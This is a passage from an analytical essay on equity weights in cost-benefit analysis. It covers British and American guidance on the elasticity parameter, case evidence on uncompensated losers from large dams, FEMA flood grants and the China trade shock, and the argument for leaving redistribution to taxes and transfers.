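The British estimates from behaviour, taxes and surveys all favour the clinic. The pooled estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 1.44 to 1.61, which excludes 1. Yet 1 remains the most common answer when researchers ask economists which value a government should use. Estimates from other settings vary more widely. Those based on foreign aid can be below 1, since rich countries give poor ones much less than a higher value would require, and some experiments on attitudes to risk and inequality produce values well above the British ones.

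### Why Hammitt thinks the weights need judgement

Hammitt argues that none of these methods can establish how much well-being a pound brings. Sen and Weymark's objection to Harsanyi also applies to the evidence from risk. Suppose someone is indifferent between a guaranteed income of £40,000 and a coin toss between £20,000 and £80,000. The logarithm of 40 is halfway between the logarithms of 20 and 80, so an analyst would conclude that η is 1. But perhaps this person dislikes uncertainty itself, and their well-being rises in direct proportion to their income, which would make η zero.

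The evidence from saving has the same weakness. People may keep their spending steady because each extra pound adds less to their well-being, or because they like a steady life. Insurance and saving could therefore both yield values near 1.5 or 2 even if well-being followed a quite different curve, which makes the agreement between the British estimates less reassuring than it looks.

Adler and the philosopher John Broome close this gap by assuming that people are neutral about risks to their own well-being. Hammitt points out that this assumption would, oddly, give a cautious person and a bold one with the same income different weights, even for a policy that involved no risk.

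To compare people whose curves differ, someone also has to decide where the curves meet, because people's behaviour doesn't show this. One common method assumes that everyone is equally well off at two chosen incomes, say a very low one and a very high one. The more cautious person then counts as better off at every income in between. Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber instead assume that people are equally well off, and gain equally from an extra pound, at a single income such as the poverty line. On their method, the more cautious person counts as worse off at every other income.

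Hammitt concludes that the choice of weights "must be judgmental". Some economists, including Daniel Acland and David Greenberg, separate the ethical question of whose well-being counts for more from the technical question of how fast the value of an extra pound falls as income rises, and expect economists to answer the second. Hammitt thinks the second needs judgement too. A government could decide directly how much an extra pound matters for someone with an income of £10,000 compared with someone on £40,000. Or it could first judge how much the money improves each person's well-being, then decide whether gains for the worse off deserve extra weight. Surveys of life satisfaction and expert opinion can inform these judgements but can't prove them right.

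Choosing weights takes judgement, but not every set of weights is acceptable. Hammitt cites a 2024 result by the economist Itai Sher, who examined a proposal to let governments base weights on any features of people they thought relevant. Sher showed that such weights lead to circular rankings unless they are consistent with a welfare function that adds up a value for each person. An official who adjusts the weights one policy at a time until each answer looks fair therefore risks ranking policies in a circle.

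The weights can also depend on things other than income. Hammitt thinks that among people with the same income, older people should probably get somewhat smaller weights, because they have fewer years left to spend the money, fewer of them support children, and poor health can limit what they can enjoy. Large medical bills would be a reason for a larger weight. But Hammitt advises against trying to measure how efficiently each person turns money into well-being, because nobody can reliably identify a person who gains enormously from small sums. An adviser who followed this advice would also avoid Sen's case, in which a disabled person gets less because they benefit less, but would ignore real differences in need unless the weights took account of health directly.

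Hammitt's argument is convincing about the exact value of η, but it gives much less support to using no weights at all. Using no weights means setting η to 0, which is also a judgement, and one that few people would defend. In the example, the adviser mainly needs to defend placing η above or below about 1.1 or 1.2, because that decides between the school and the clinic.

### What the British rules require

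HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* is the British government's manual for appraising spending and regulation. To calculate the weight for an affected group, analysts first adjust household incomes for the number of adults and children, since the same income supports a single person better than a family of four. They then divide the national median income by the group's median income and raise the result to the power of 1.3. The February edition keeps this exponent from earlier editions.

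The manual lets analysts use these weights but does not generally require them to. If a policy has only minor effects on distribution, they can describe those effects in words. If the effects are significant, they should report the costs and benefits for each group, perhaps in plain money terms. If the effects are highly significant, or redistribution is one of the policy's aims, they should also estimate how the policy affects each group's welfare. Analysts who apply weights must also show the unweighted figures, so ministers can see how much difference the weights make. The manual also tells ministers not to base a decision on a single figure.

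The Treasury uses a different value of η when it compares people living at different times. Future people will probably be richer, so an extra pound should do them less good, and the discount rate makes an allowance for this. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) builds up the standard rate as follows:

0.5% for impatience + 1% for catastrophic risk + (η × 2% growth in consumption) = 3.5%

This requires η to be 1. The guidance lists 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 as plausible values, but 1.0 is only what the Treasury assumed in 2003. If the Treasury used 1.3 here as well, the rate would be 4.1%, and a £100 benefit in 30 years would be worth £30 today instead of £36. In the region, the η that the Treasury uses to compare people at different times would put the school first, while the η it uses to compare people with different incomes would put the clinic first.

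Freeman and Groom recommend using 1.25 for both purposes. They accept that fairness between people alive today and fairness between generations are different questions, and they present the single value as a convention that makes appraisals simpler and easier to understand. The British estimates point to a value near 1.5. They chose a lower one because some of that evidence concerns private saving and insurance, and because many of the experts they surveyed preferred something closer to 1. At 1.25 the clinic leads the school by 12.0 to 10.3. (The higher value would raise the discount rate by itself, but the review also expects slower growth, and its recommended rate is 3%.)

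The review found that departments use equity weights inconsistently, and it recommends using them routinely. It also found a mismatch between the Treasury's weights and its discount rate. The weights compare each group's income with the median, but the discount rate is based on the growth of average consumption. In Britain, median income has tended to grow more slowly. In one of Freeman and Groom's illustrations, average consumption grows by 2% a year and median income by 1.6%. With the value of 1 that the Treasury uses in discounting, the mismatch would understate weighted benefits 30 years away by about 11%.

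A fixed weight also doesn't reflect changes in the group's relative income. In the same illustration, a poor area's income grows by only 0.7% a year. With an exponent of 1.3, its weight should be about 41% higher after 30 years. An analyst who uses today's weight throughout will therefore undervalue a project whose benefits reach such an area slowly.

In June, HM Treasury promised in its *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026) to consider the recommendations and respond formally. The response is now among the documents in its *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026), and anyone who plans to use the weights should check it before choosing an exponent.

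### The American guidance and its critics

In November 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal regulation, revised Circular A-4, its guidance on regulatory analysis. The new version let agencies weight costs and benefits by income, with η set at 1.4. The Food and Drug Administration published a weighted analysis in 2024. In January 2025 a new administration ordered the guidance rescinded, and agencies went back to the 2003 version, which Hammitt notes does not endorse weighting.

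Kip Viscusi, an economist known for work on how people value risks to their lives, was among the peer reviewers who had objected to the weights. One complaint was that they destroy the test of efficiency, because a weighted total doesn't show whether a policy produces more than it costs, as an unweighted total does. Suppose a project costs each person in the middle group 5 thousand and brings each person in the poorest group 1 thousand. It wastes four-fifths of the money, but at η = 1.4 its weighted total is +2.0. A cash payment that lost half its value on the way would help the poorest just as much and cost each person in the middle group only 2 thousand.

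Defenders of weighting reply that an agency can publish both totals, as the Green Book requires, so readers can still check whether a project is efficient. They also point out that the unweighted total uses weights too, all equal to 1. Both replies are sound, but neither justifies the wasteful project. The cash payment is clearly better, if the government would actually make it, and an analyst who looks only at the weighted total might never consider it.

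The reviewers also objected to the treatment of deaths. American agencies normally value a given reduction in the risk of death equally for everyone, although richer people would pay more for it. The 2023 guidance left these values unweighted but allowed weights on other costs and benefits. Suppose someone with an income of £10,000 must pay £100 for a safety rule that reduces their own risk of death by an amount the agency values at £200. The rule passes an unweighted test. With η at 1, the cost becomes £400 and the benefit stays at £200. The rule then fails, so weighting meant to help poor people seems to deny them protection.

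The defence of a uniform value is that it already contains an equity weight. If people would pay 0.5% of their income for this reduction in risk, that is £50 for someone on £10,000, £200 for someone on £40,000 and £800 for someone on £160,000. At η = 1, weighting those sums gives £200 in every case, which is the agency's figure. Weighting that figure again would count the poor person's benefit twice. The verdict on the safety rule also makes sense, because the rule would charge someone on £10,000 £100 for something worth £50 to them.

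This defence is exactly right only if the amount people would pay rises with income at the rate η implies. With η at 1.4, as in the guidance, the three weighted sums would be about £348, £200 and £115, so a uniform £200 gives too little weight to the poor person's safety and too much to the rich person's. The reviewers were right that the guidance was not fully consistent. But removing the weights from costs would make the inconsistency worse, because the rule would then pass even though the poor person would rather keep the money.

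Reviewers' remaining objection was that the value of η is disputed and so much depends on it. Raising it from 1 to 1.4 increases the weight on the poorest group from 4 to 7 and moves the clinic ahead of the school. An official who wanted a particular answer could look for an estimate that supported it. A government can limit this by publishing a single value of η in advance for all departments, as the Treasury and the Office of Management and Budget did. That doesn't settle whether 1.4 is a better estimate than 1, and a new government can replace the value with 0, as happened in Washington.

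## What happened to losers who were not compensated

When a government approves a policy based on its unweighted total of gains and losses, the people who lose must rely on later compensation or on gains from later policies. Hicks expected gains and losses to even out for most people over many such decisions. The best evidence on whether they do comes from large dams, American flood defences and American trade with China. Governments usually compared a dam's costs and benefits before building it, and American flood grants require a formal cost-benefit analysis. The opening of trade with China did not have to pass such a test, but economists defended it by its gains for the economy as a whole.

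### Dams and the people they displaced

By 2000 the world had more than 45,000 large dams, which had cost over $2 trillion. They generated 19% of the world's electricity, and 30% to 40% of irrigated land depended on them. The World Commission on Dams, whose 12 members included people from the dam industry and opponents of dams, spent more than two years examining the costs of these benefits and who had borne them. Its report, *Dams and Development* (2000), describes the usual method of approval as a balance sheet, in which a dam went ahead if its expected benefits exceeded its predicted costs, even when some people received the benefits and others bore the costs.

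The Commission estimated that dams had forced between 40 and 80 million people from their homes. The official figure for China is 10.2 million between 1950 and 1990, and estimates for India run from 16 to 38 million. The ranges are wide because few governments collected this information systematically. These counts also leave out people who kept their homes but lost their livelihoods. The Manantali dam on the Senegal River, for example, cut off between 500,000 and 800,000 people from the seasonal floodplains that had provided some or most of their livelihood.

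The benefits often went to people who lived far away. The Kariba dam, on the border of Zambia and Zimbabwe, supplied cheap electricity to mines and cities. It displaced 57,000 people, most of them Tonga subsistence farmers. When the Tonga resisted, the authorities shot and killed eight people. The Grand Coulee dam in the United States flooded Native American land and destroyed salmon fisheries, while its power went to industry and households in a city about 250 kilometres away.

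But not all the beneficiaries were rich. Two South African dams on the Orange River created or saved about 40,000 jobs, mostly for people whom the apartheid government had marginalised. In Turkey, irrigation from the Aslantas dam greatly improved the living standards of thousands of farmers. A fair judgement of these dams has to include such gains, even though they seldom went to the people who had moved.

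### Sardar Sarovar

The dispute over the Sardar Sarovar dam on India's Narmada River shows that an official count can be badly wrong. The World Commission on Dams collected successive estimates of how many people the dam's reservoir would displace.

| Estimate | Families | People |
|---|---|---|
| Narmada tribunal, 1979 | 6,147 | 39,700 |
| World Bank mission, 1987 | 12,000 | 60,000 |
| Project authorities, 1991 | 27,000 | |
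| Three state governments, by 2000 | 41,000 | 205,000 |

The last figure still leaves out at least 157,000 people displaced by the canals. Including them brings the total to about nine times the 1979 estimate. Undercounting displaced people makes a project look better than it is, because the analysis omits their losses. An AI system that used the tribunal's figure to appraise the dam would have made the same mistake, however carefully it weighed the numbers.

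The World Bank approved a $450 million loan for the dam in 1985. Human Rights Watch (1992) reported that growing criticism in India and abroad then led the Bank to take the unprecedented step of sending an independent team to investigate. The team's remit was to assess resettlement and the environmental effects (Himal, *Executive directors do not heed independent review*). Bradford Morse, a former head of the United Nations Development Programme, led the team, which published its report in June 1992.

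The Morse review criticised the Bank for failing to follow its own 1980 and 1982 resettlement policies. It also doubted that Gujarat, the state that stood to gain most of the water, could resettle everyone in the two neighbouring states whom the reservoir would displace. Down To Earth's *There are no new insights in the Morse committee's recommendations* welcomed these findings but called the recommendations disappointing and hollow. The Government of Gujarat defended its planning and proposed that other Indian projects adopt the same improved procedures.

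The Bank's managers wrote a follow-up paper for its executive directors. In October the Independent Review (1992) wrote to the Bank's president to complain that this paper ignored or misrepresented the review's main findings. The Bank cancelled the loan the next year. According to *Muddy waters* (Wade 2011), the Bank had never before ended an agreement because of environmental damage or the treatment of displaced people.

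India continued building the dam. Resettlement had begun in 1984, but by 2000 the authorities had resettled fewer than 20% of the people they recognised as displaced. Gujarat's policy gave replacement land to men and adult sons, so women who had farmed the old land received none of their own. River Resource Hub's *New Independent Review Documents Failure of Narmada River Dam*, a campaigners' summary of a later study, reports that the dam also had lower benefits and higher costs than planned. Its supporters still call it the lifeline of Gujarat, a dry state where many cities need the dam for drinking water.

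### What displaced people received

Most governments promised displaced people compensation, usually cash or replacement land. People most often missed out because they had no legal title. At Grand Coulee, at Tarbela in Pakistan, at Aslantas and at Tucuruí in Brazil, the authorities paid only people who could prove they owned land, which excluded tenants, herders, fishers and people who gathered food in forests. At the Kao Laem dam in Thailand, members of the Karen ethnic group, who made up a fifth of those displaced, did not qualify for resettlement because they lacked residence permits.

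Some losses became clear only after construction. When work began on Thailand's Pak Mun dam in 1991, officials counted 241 displaced families. Another 1,459 households later had to move, and the dam damaged fisheries that many more people relied on. By March 2000, after long protests, the Thai government had paid interim compensation to 6,204 households but had not decided what to do about the permanent loss of the fish.

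Even people who qualified could wait years for payment or receive too little to buy similar land. At Tarbela, about two-thirds of the 96,000 displaced people were entitled to farmland elsewhere, but one province supplied less than it had promised, and some 20,000 people got no land. The World Commission on Dams' *Displacement, Resettlement, Rehabilitation, Reparation and Development* describes how officials took an Indian villager, Nanhe, by truck to a district office. They told him that a reservoir would flood his village in the next monsoon, only months away, and gave him 540 rupees as the first instalment of his compensation.

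The World Commission on Dams gathered figures on how displaced people fared. At least 46% of the 10 million people resettled for Chinese reservoirs were living in extreme poverty, and about 75% of those displaced in India had not regained a livelihood. These two figures are only rough evidence of harm, because they don't show how many of the people were already poor before they moved. A 1993 study of Indonesia's Kedung Ombo dam gave more direct evidence, finding that 72% of the 32,000 people displaced were worse off after they moved.

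### Flood grants and the price of houses

People who lose from the way a government divides a grant budget are harder to identify than people whose land is flooded by a dam, because nothing visible happens to them when, for example, they don't get a flood wall.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-94 sets the rules of cost-benefit analysis for many federal grants, which total between $40 billion and $50 billion a year. The same office's Circular A-4 covers regulation. Liscow and Sunstein, in *Efficiency vs. Welfare in Benefit–Cost Analysis*, found that the 1992 version of A-94 openly relied on the compensation test. It based the goal of maximising net benefits on "the premise that gainers could fully compensate the losers and still be better off". It also told agencies to state whether anyone would pay such compensation.

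Legal scholars Zachary Liscow and Cass Sunstein know of no spending decision in which an agency followed that instruction. They also point out that it made little sense, because a town that receives a flood wall will not send money back to the taxpayers who funded it, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has no power to make it do so. Neither is a neutral observer, since Liscow led the circular's 2023 revision and Sunstein took part in it, but the old text supports their account of its premise.

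FEMA traditionally considered an application only if the project's benefits exceeded its costs. It measured the benefit of a flood wall mainly by the cost of replacing the buildings behind it, and buildings in rich places cost more. Liscow and Sunstein illustrate this with an invented example of two communities that each want a $10 million levee. They assume each levee would save homes from certain destruction and have no other benefits.

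| | Richer community | Poorer community |
|---|---|---|
| Household income | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| Homes saved | 50 | 100 |
| Value of each home | $210,000 | $90,000 |
| Unweighted benefit | $10.5 million | $9.0 million |
| Equity weight, with η = 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Weighted benefit | $5.25 million | $13.5 million |

The unweighted test approves the richer community's levee and rejects the poorer community's, because the latter's $9 million benefit is less than its cost. Yet the poorer community's levee would save twice as many homes, for people who would find it much harder to replace them. With weighting, the poorer community comes first at any value of η above about 0.14, which is far below the estimates that economists usually defend.

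The same thing happens with other benefits that people pay for. The Department of Transportation puts a higher value on an hour saved by travellers with higher earnings, which favours roads and railways that serve them. Liscow and Sunstein argue that such choices can also reinforce one another. Public investment makes a rich area richer, so its residents can pay more for the next project, which then also passes more easily. If they are right, the same places keep getting the projects, and Hicks's expectation fails in grant programmes because of the method itself.

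It is less clear how much protection poor communities have actually lost this way. The two levees are hypothetical, and a count of real communities that FEMA turned away would be stronger evidence. The criticism did reach the government. In 2022 *Politico* ran a headline accusing FEMA of helping white and rich Americans escape floods, and the director of the Office of Management and Budget apologised to Congress for guidance that had treated poorer communities unfairly. The 2023 revision made social welfare the goal and allowed agencies to use equity weights with η at 1.4, and FEMA began work on a pilot. A simpler method would be to value every home at the national average, as agencies already do with lives. The poorer community's levee would then rank higher because it saves more homes, but the method would sometimes misdirect money by ignoring real differences in what a flood would destroy.

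### How often agencies report who loses

Critics of equity weights usually want agencies to report an unweighted total and, separately, a policy's effects on different groups. This would give officials the information they need without building a contested judgement into the numbers. American agencies have had such instructions for decades. The 1992 version of Circular A-94 called for them to analyse significant effects by income, region or demographic group, and two presidential orders directed them to consider distribution when writing regulations.

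According to Liscow and Sunstein, agencies never produced this analysis for spending decisions and seldom did so for regulations. They qualify the claim about spending with "to the best of our knowledge", and outsiders would find it hard to check because analyses of grant applications are not usually public. They suggest that agencies may have ignored the instruction partly because nobody had told them how to carry it out. Agencies were asked for a description but not told how it should affect their decisions. An official could spend weeks working out who gained and who lost, and whether the project qualified would still depend on the ratio of benefits to costs.

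Defenders of the compensation test leave elected politicians to decide whether to compensate the losers. Politicians can't make that decision if the analysis never mentions the losers, which is a serious problem for this defense.

### Trade with China

In 2000 Congress gave China permanent normal trade relations, which ended the yearly uncertainty over US tariffs on Chinese goods, and in 2001 China joined the World Trade Organization. Economists had known since David Ricardo that freer trade creates losers as well as winners, but most expected the losses to be thinly spread. They thought that if a furniture factory in North Carolina closed, its workers would find other jobs or move, and the effect on wages would be shared by everyone in the country with similar skills.

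David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson (2013) compared 722 local labour markets between 1990 and 2007, some of which made the kinds of goods that China had begun to export. They found that the losses stayed where the factories had been. For every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, households' annual wage income fell by $549 per working-age adult, or about 2%. The share of people in work fell nearly three times as much among those who had not gone to college as among those who had.

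Wages outside manufacturing also fell, by about 0.8% for each $1,000 of imports per worker, because people without jobs spent less in local businesses and competed for the remaining work. Public benefits rose slightly in the same places. The table shows the increase per resident for each $1,000 of imports per worker.

| Benefit | Annual increase per resident |
|---|---|
| Medical benefits | $18.27 |
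| Retirement benefits | $10.00 |
| Disability benefits | $8.40 |
| Federal income assistance | $7.20 |
| Education and training | $3.71 |
| Unemployment benefits | $3.42 |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | $0.23 |
| All benefits, including others | $57.73 |

Several of these estimates are imprecise, but the total is clearly small beside the loss. The extra benefits come to about $113 when divided among workers instead of all residents, a fifth of the $549 loss. Most of the money came from programmes for people who were old, ill or poor. The one programme that Congress designed for victims of foreign competition provided 23 cents. Autor and colleagues also apply a standard estimate that raising a dollar in tax costs the economy 40 cents by discouraging work and investment. At that rate, replacing the $549 through taxes would have cost about $769.

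An area as a whole could still have gained, because cheaper goods benefited everyone. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) therefore combines its local estimates with other economists' estimates of the national gain. Its method shows only how much worse one place did than another, so the number of places that lost outright depends on how large the national gain was.

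| Assumed national gain in real income | Areas where average income fell | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22% | 223 | 32.8% |
| 0.44% | 173 | 15.9% |
| 1.25% | 82 | 6.3% |

The smallest estimate of the national gain from trade with China comes from detailed models of the whole economy, and the largest from a study of how much Chinese imports reduced consumer prices. In the most favourable case, about 94% of Americans lived in areas that gained on average. In the least favourable, a third lived in areas that lost, and the national gain was worth about $110 a year to someone with an income of $50,000. The estimates give some support both to economists who call the gains broad and to those who call them small.

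### Did the losses even out?

Chinese competition stopped intensifying around 2010, but in 2021 Autor and colleagues found that employment rates and incomes in the exposed areas were still lower in 2019. Few people had left, and those who did were mostly immigrants or Americans between 25 and 39.

*How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) tracked both places and individual workers, and its findings for the two seem to conflict. By 2013, new jobs in shops, schools, restaurants and health care had replaced all the manufacturing jobs lost in exposed areas, and employment there then grew faster than elsewhere. But most of the new jobs paid badly, and they went largely to people who had been too young to work in 2000 or who had arrived from abroad. Women filled more than three-quarters of the new jobs.

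The original factory workers mostly stayed in manufacturing until they retired, and their pay grew more slowly than that of similar workers elsewhere. Few moved into the growing industries. Workers who had started in the best-paid third of the national wage distribution had almost caught up with their counterparts elsewhere by 2019, but many who had started in the lowest-paid third were no longer employed.

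The gains and losses evened out in these towns' total employment, but not for the people living there. A 20-year-old's new job in a clinic does not help a 58-year-old furniture worker unless some of the town's new income reaches that worker too. Hicks's defence of uncompensated losses is about people, so this evidence counts against it, at least for one very large change over two decades. Some of the workers may have gained from other policies in the same years, which a study of trade alone would not detect.

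### What became of Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance was supposed to compensate these workers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers and the TAA Reauthorization Act of 2015* (2019), a group of workers could claim help if they had lost their jobs because the work moved abroad or because of competing imports. Workers at some suppliers and customers of affected firms could also qualify. Those conditions excluded many of the people who lost out. A waiter who lost his job because his customers no longer had wages to spend would have struggled to show that imports were the cause.

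Few of those who could have qualified received much. In 2007 the programme paid out about $2 per American. Autor and colleagues cite research by the economist Benjamin Hyman as evidence that it helped some displaced workers, but they judge it "far too small" to have reached most of those who lost jobs to imports. They also question the principle of covering only job losses caused by imports, since losing a job to a machine does as much harm.

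The 2015 law that renewed the programme also provided for its end. The phase-out began on 1 July 2022, and the Department of Labor may not accept new petitions or decide old ones until Congress acts (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Workers certified before that date can still receive help. The Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025) gives examples of workers who lost eligibility, including about 1,925 Electrolux employees in Tennessee and 1,400 at Fiat Chrysler in Illinois. It also reports that 1,147 petitions, covering 192,296 workers, were still undecided in March 2025.

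The programme's funding fell after the law lapsed. Department of Labor budget figures show an appropriation of $633.6 million in 2021, $50.3 million in 2026 and a request for $28.8 million in 2027. The main compensation scheme for trade has been closed to new applicants for more than four years, while the trade that justified it continues. A bill introduced in the U.S. House in March 2026 would revive it. The economist's claim that winners could pay the losers was as true in 2023 as in 2021, but a worker who lost a job in 2023 could no longer apply for compensation.

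### Losers who were paid

Governments can compensate people properly when they decide to. When Brazil planned the Itá dam, local people campaigned for years until the power company, Electrosul, agreed to negotiate. They won a share of the benefits, moved together as a community and managed the resettlement themselves. At Zimapán in Mexico, negotiation left people more satisfied, though some would have preferred other terms. Officials planning Uganda's Mubuku III power project met local councils early enough to reroute canals so that fewer people had to move, which is better than compensating them afterwards.

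The evidence from these cases is mostly about fair treatment and satisfaction, and a follow-up of household incomes would be more convincing. The cases were also relatively manageable. The World Commission on Dams found that resettlement tends to go worse the more people a dam displaces. China's Danjiangkou dam flooded 345 villages, and although the government tried hard to improve living standards there in the 1980s and 1990s, about 35,000 of the people resettled around one city were still below the official poverty line in 1996. Governments may therefore find it hardest to compensate the losers from projects with large total benefits.

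The United States made a much larger payment when it ended its tobacco quotas. Since the 1930s, growers had needed a quota to sell their crop at the supported price, and the quotas had become valuable property that owners could rent out. The Fair and Equitable Tobacco Reform Act of 2004 abolished the quotas and paid quota owners $7 per pound of quota and growers up to $3, in instalments over ten years. A levy on tobacco manufacturers and importers funded the payments.

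Quota holders were easier to compensate than a furniture town. Government records already listed every quota and its size, so nobody had to estimate who had lost or how much. The law that imposed the loss also created the payment and named the payer. The losers were also well organised, and some were not poor. Compensation in this case followed political strength and good records more than need, and people displaced from a forest without title to it had neither the political strength nor the records.

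### A dam that fails without any weights

An unweighted analysis can favour the weaker side. In northern Nigeria, the floodplains where the Hadejia and Jama'are rivers meet provide crops, grazing, fish and firewood. Two dams upstream had already reduced the largest floods from 300,000 hectares to between 70,000 and 100,000, and planners wanted to build a third at Kafin Zaki. Researchers cited by the World Commission on Dams compared the value of the irrigation upstream with what people downstream would lose.

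The floodplain produced benefits worth $32 for every thousand cubic metres of water. The main irrigation scheme produced $1.73, or 4 cents after operating costs. Building all the planned dams and irrigation schemes would have caused a net loss of about $20 million. Releasing water to imitate natural floods would have reduced the loss only to about $16 million. A government that used ordinary cost-benefit analysis and counted the fishers and farmers downstream would have had good reason to stop building.

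This result did not require equity weights. A simpler rule of helping poor farmers might have led to the wrong result, since the irrigation schemes also served farmers. Adding up everyone's gains and losses protects people from projects that waste money, many of which harm the poor, but only if the analyst counts the effects downstream.

### Bad forecasts, weak politics or the wrong rule

Much of the harm from dams came from bad forecasts. Together, the World Bank-financed projects that involved resettlement displaced 47% more people than the Bank had estimated at approval. The World Commission on Dams also found that a significant number of dams failed the limited cost-benefit test used to justify them when evaluators repeated it after construction. Accurate unweighted totals would have stopped those dams. For Sardar Sarovar, nobody can calculate an accurate total without much better figures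 for both its costs and its benefits.

Better forecasts would not always be enough, because an unweighted rule can approve a loss even when it is counted accurately. If the road in the numerical example took the poorest group's entire income of 10 thousand, instead of the forecast 2 thousand, the richest group would still gain 20 thousand. The corrected analysis would show a net gain of 10 thousand, and the road would still pass. The Commission suspected that something similar had happened with real dams, noting that the authorities sometimes knew about the social costs and judged the sacrifice worth making.

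The two levees show the effect of the rule most clearly. Both analysts have the same correct figures for homes, incomes and construction costs. One funds the richer community's levee and the other funds the poorer community's, only because they weight a dollar differently.

Changing the rule might have made much less difference for trade with China. If well-being is the logarithm of income, total well-being rises whenever the average percentage change in income across the population is positive. Autor and colleagues' 2021 estimates compare each area with the national average, so the differences between areas cancel out when weighted by population, leaving the national gain of between 0.22% and 1.25%. On this rough calculation, trade with China also increases the utilitarian sum. But the calculation assumes that everyone in an area had the same percentage change in income, although low-paid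 workers lost a larger share of their earnings, and it leaves out the harm unemployment does beyond lost income. A prioritarian function, or a higher η, might reverse the result if the losses fell mainly on people who were already poor.

A government that opened trade and replaced the lost wages would have done better by the workers who lost them than one that only opened trade. Autor and colleagues do not regard their findings as an argument for tariffs, and they note that the American tariffs of 2018 raised prices without increasing employment in the protected industries. The failure to compensate workers was political, but the compensation test made it easier by allowing advisers to count the policy as an improvement before anyone had arranged a payment.

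These cases don't show how often choosing policies by unweighted totals leaves people badly off. Dams, disaster grants and Chinese imports have attracted so much research partly because their losers were numerous and angry. Even the World Commission on Dams examined only about 1,000 of 45,000 dams, most of them briefly. A fair test would take a random sample of approved policies and follow the same people through all of them for several decades. It would also need a comparison with governments that used equity weights, but until recently very few had used them for long enough.

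## Whether distribution should be left to taxes and transfers

Many economists accept that people who lose from public projects often aren't compensated, but think project appraisal shouldn't be used to help them. They would choose the project with the largest total monetary value and redistribute through income tax and cash benefits. On this view, a minister who builds the school instead of the road for the sake of equality leaves everyone, including the poor, poorer than necessary. If that is right, utilitarians and prioritarians should both build the road.

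### How a tax change can replace the school

The compensation test already showed that the road's winners could repay everyone who would have preferred the school and still have 3 thousand left. But real governments move money through taxes, and taxes discourage work. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *Distributional Objectives Should Affect Taxes but Not Program Choice or Design*, set out conditions under which this makes no difference. In their model, people differ in ability and choose how much to work, the government can observe only their incomes, and each project's benefits depend on income. Applied to the region, the reasoning goes as follows:

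1. With the school, people in the three groups have 9, 56 and 160 thousand.
2. With the road, they have 8, 40 and 180 thousand.
3. The government builds the road and changes the tax at each income level to cancel the difference. The richest pay 20 more, the middle group receives 16 and the poorest receive 1, so everyone has what the school would have given them.
4. Nobody has a new reason to work less. Moving up from the poorest group to the middle one brings an extra 47 thousand under either plan, and moving from the middle group to the richest brings an extra 104 thousand.
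5. The government has collected 20 and paid out 17. It gives each group 1 of the remaining 3, and they end up with 10, 57 and 161 thousand.

Everyone is better off with the package than with the school. If well-being is the logarithm of income, the package raises total well-being by 0.360 and the school raises it by 0.231, but the package is better under any welfare function that rises with Pareto improvements.

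The fourth step is the least obvious. The school already discourages people from becoming high earners, because someone who moves up from the middle group loses a benefit worth 16 thousand. The tax change takes a lot from high earners, but it replaces that disincentive with one of the same size.

If T(z) is the tax on an income of z and b(z) is the project's benefit at that income, the government can charge T(z) + b(z). This leaves everyone as well off as they would be without the project and raises extra revenue equal to the project's total benefit. The government pays the project's cost out of that revenue, so the project with the largest net benefit leaves the most money to share.

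*Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax* (Kaplow and Shavell 1994) extended the argument to legal rules. Suppose accidents cost each person $1,000 a year under an efficient liability rule. A court could help the poor by charging rich people more than the harm they cause and poor people less, but the rich would then take too much care and the poor too little. In Kaplow and Shavell's example, accident costs under this redistributive rule rise steadily with income, from $500 for someone with no income to $2,000 for someone on $100,000. If incomes are spread evenly over that range, the average cost is $1,250, so the rule wastes $250 per person a year.

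The government can get the same redistribution without the waste. It restores the efficient rule, raises the income tax rate from 20% to 21.5% and increases the payment to people with no income from $2,000 to $2,500. People at every level of earnings then have as much as before, and average tax revenue rises from $8,000 to $8,250. The government can use the extra $250 to make everyone better off.

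### The road with a simpler transfer

A government might not adjust taxes for all three groups. Suppose that after building the road, it takes 8 thousand from each person in the richest group and gives the money to the poorest group. The richest would each have 172 thousand, still 12 thousand more than they have now. The table shows how total well-being changes when some of the money is lost in the transfer.

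| Share of the 8 thousand lost | Income of the poorest | Change in total well-being |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | +0.542 |
| Half | 12 | +0.255 |
| Three quarters | 10 | +0.072 |

The school raises total well-being by 0.231, so the road with a transfer does better as long as less than about 53% of the transfer is lost. If half is lost, even a prioritarian who sets γ at 1 would prefer the road to the clinic, though only by 0.090 to 0.080. Without any transfer, the road lowers total well-being by 0.105. A utilitarian adviser's recommendation therefore depends on whether the transfer will be made and how much of it will reach the recipients.

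### What it costs to move money

Hylland and Zeckhauser's proof fails if benefits depend on people's ability instead of their income. Suppose the road brings 20 thousand to certain skilled people no matter how much they choose to earn. A tax on high incomes takes the gain back only from those who keep earning high incomes, and some skilled people will work less to avoid the tax.

Hendren (2020), in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, estimated the cost of redistributing money through the American tax system. Using tax returns from 2012 and other studies' estimates of how people respond to taxes, he found that a tax cut worth $1 to high earners costs the government about $0.65, because they earn more and pay tax on the extra. Giving $1 to low earners through the earned income tax credit, which tops up wages, costs about $1.15, partly because some people change their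 earnings to get a larger credit. Taking $1 from high earners therefore provides about $0.57 to low earners. At that rate, the road with the transfer of 8 thousand raises total well-being by 0.297.

Hendren uses these costs as weights on a project's gains and losses. Economists call them inverse-optimum weights because they are the moral weights that would make the existing tax schedule the best one. Tax theory usually works in the other direction, starting with moral weights and looking for the best schedule.

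For illustration, we can apply Hendren's American weights to the region, using 1.15 for the poorest group, 1 for the middle group and 0.65 for the richest. The middle group gets a weight of 1 because its income is close to $43,000, where Hendren's weights cross 1.

| | Unweighted total | Total with inverse-optimum weights |
|---|---|---|
| Road | +18 | +10.7 |
| School | +15 | +14.9 |
| Clinic | +1 | +2.0 |

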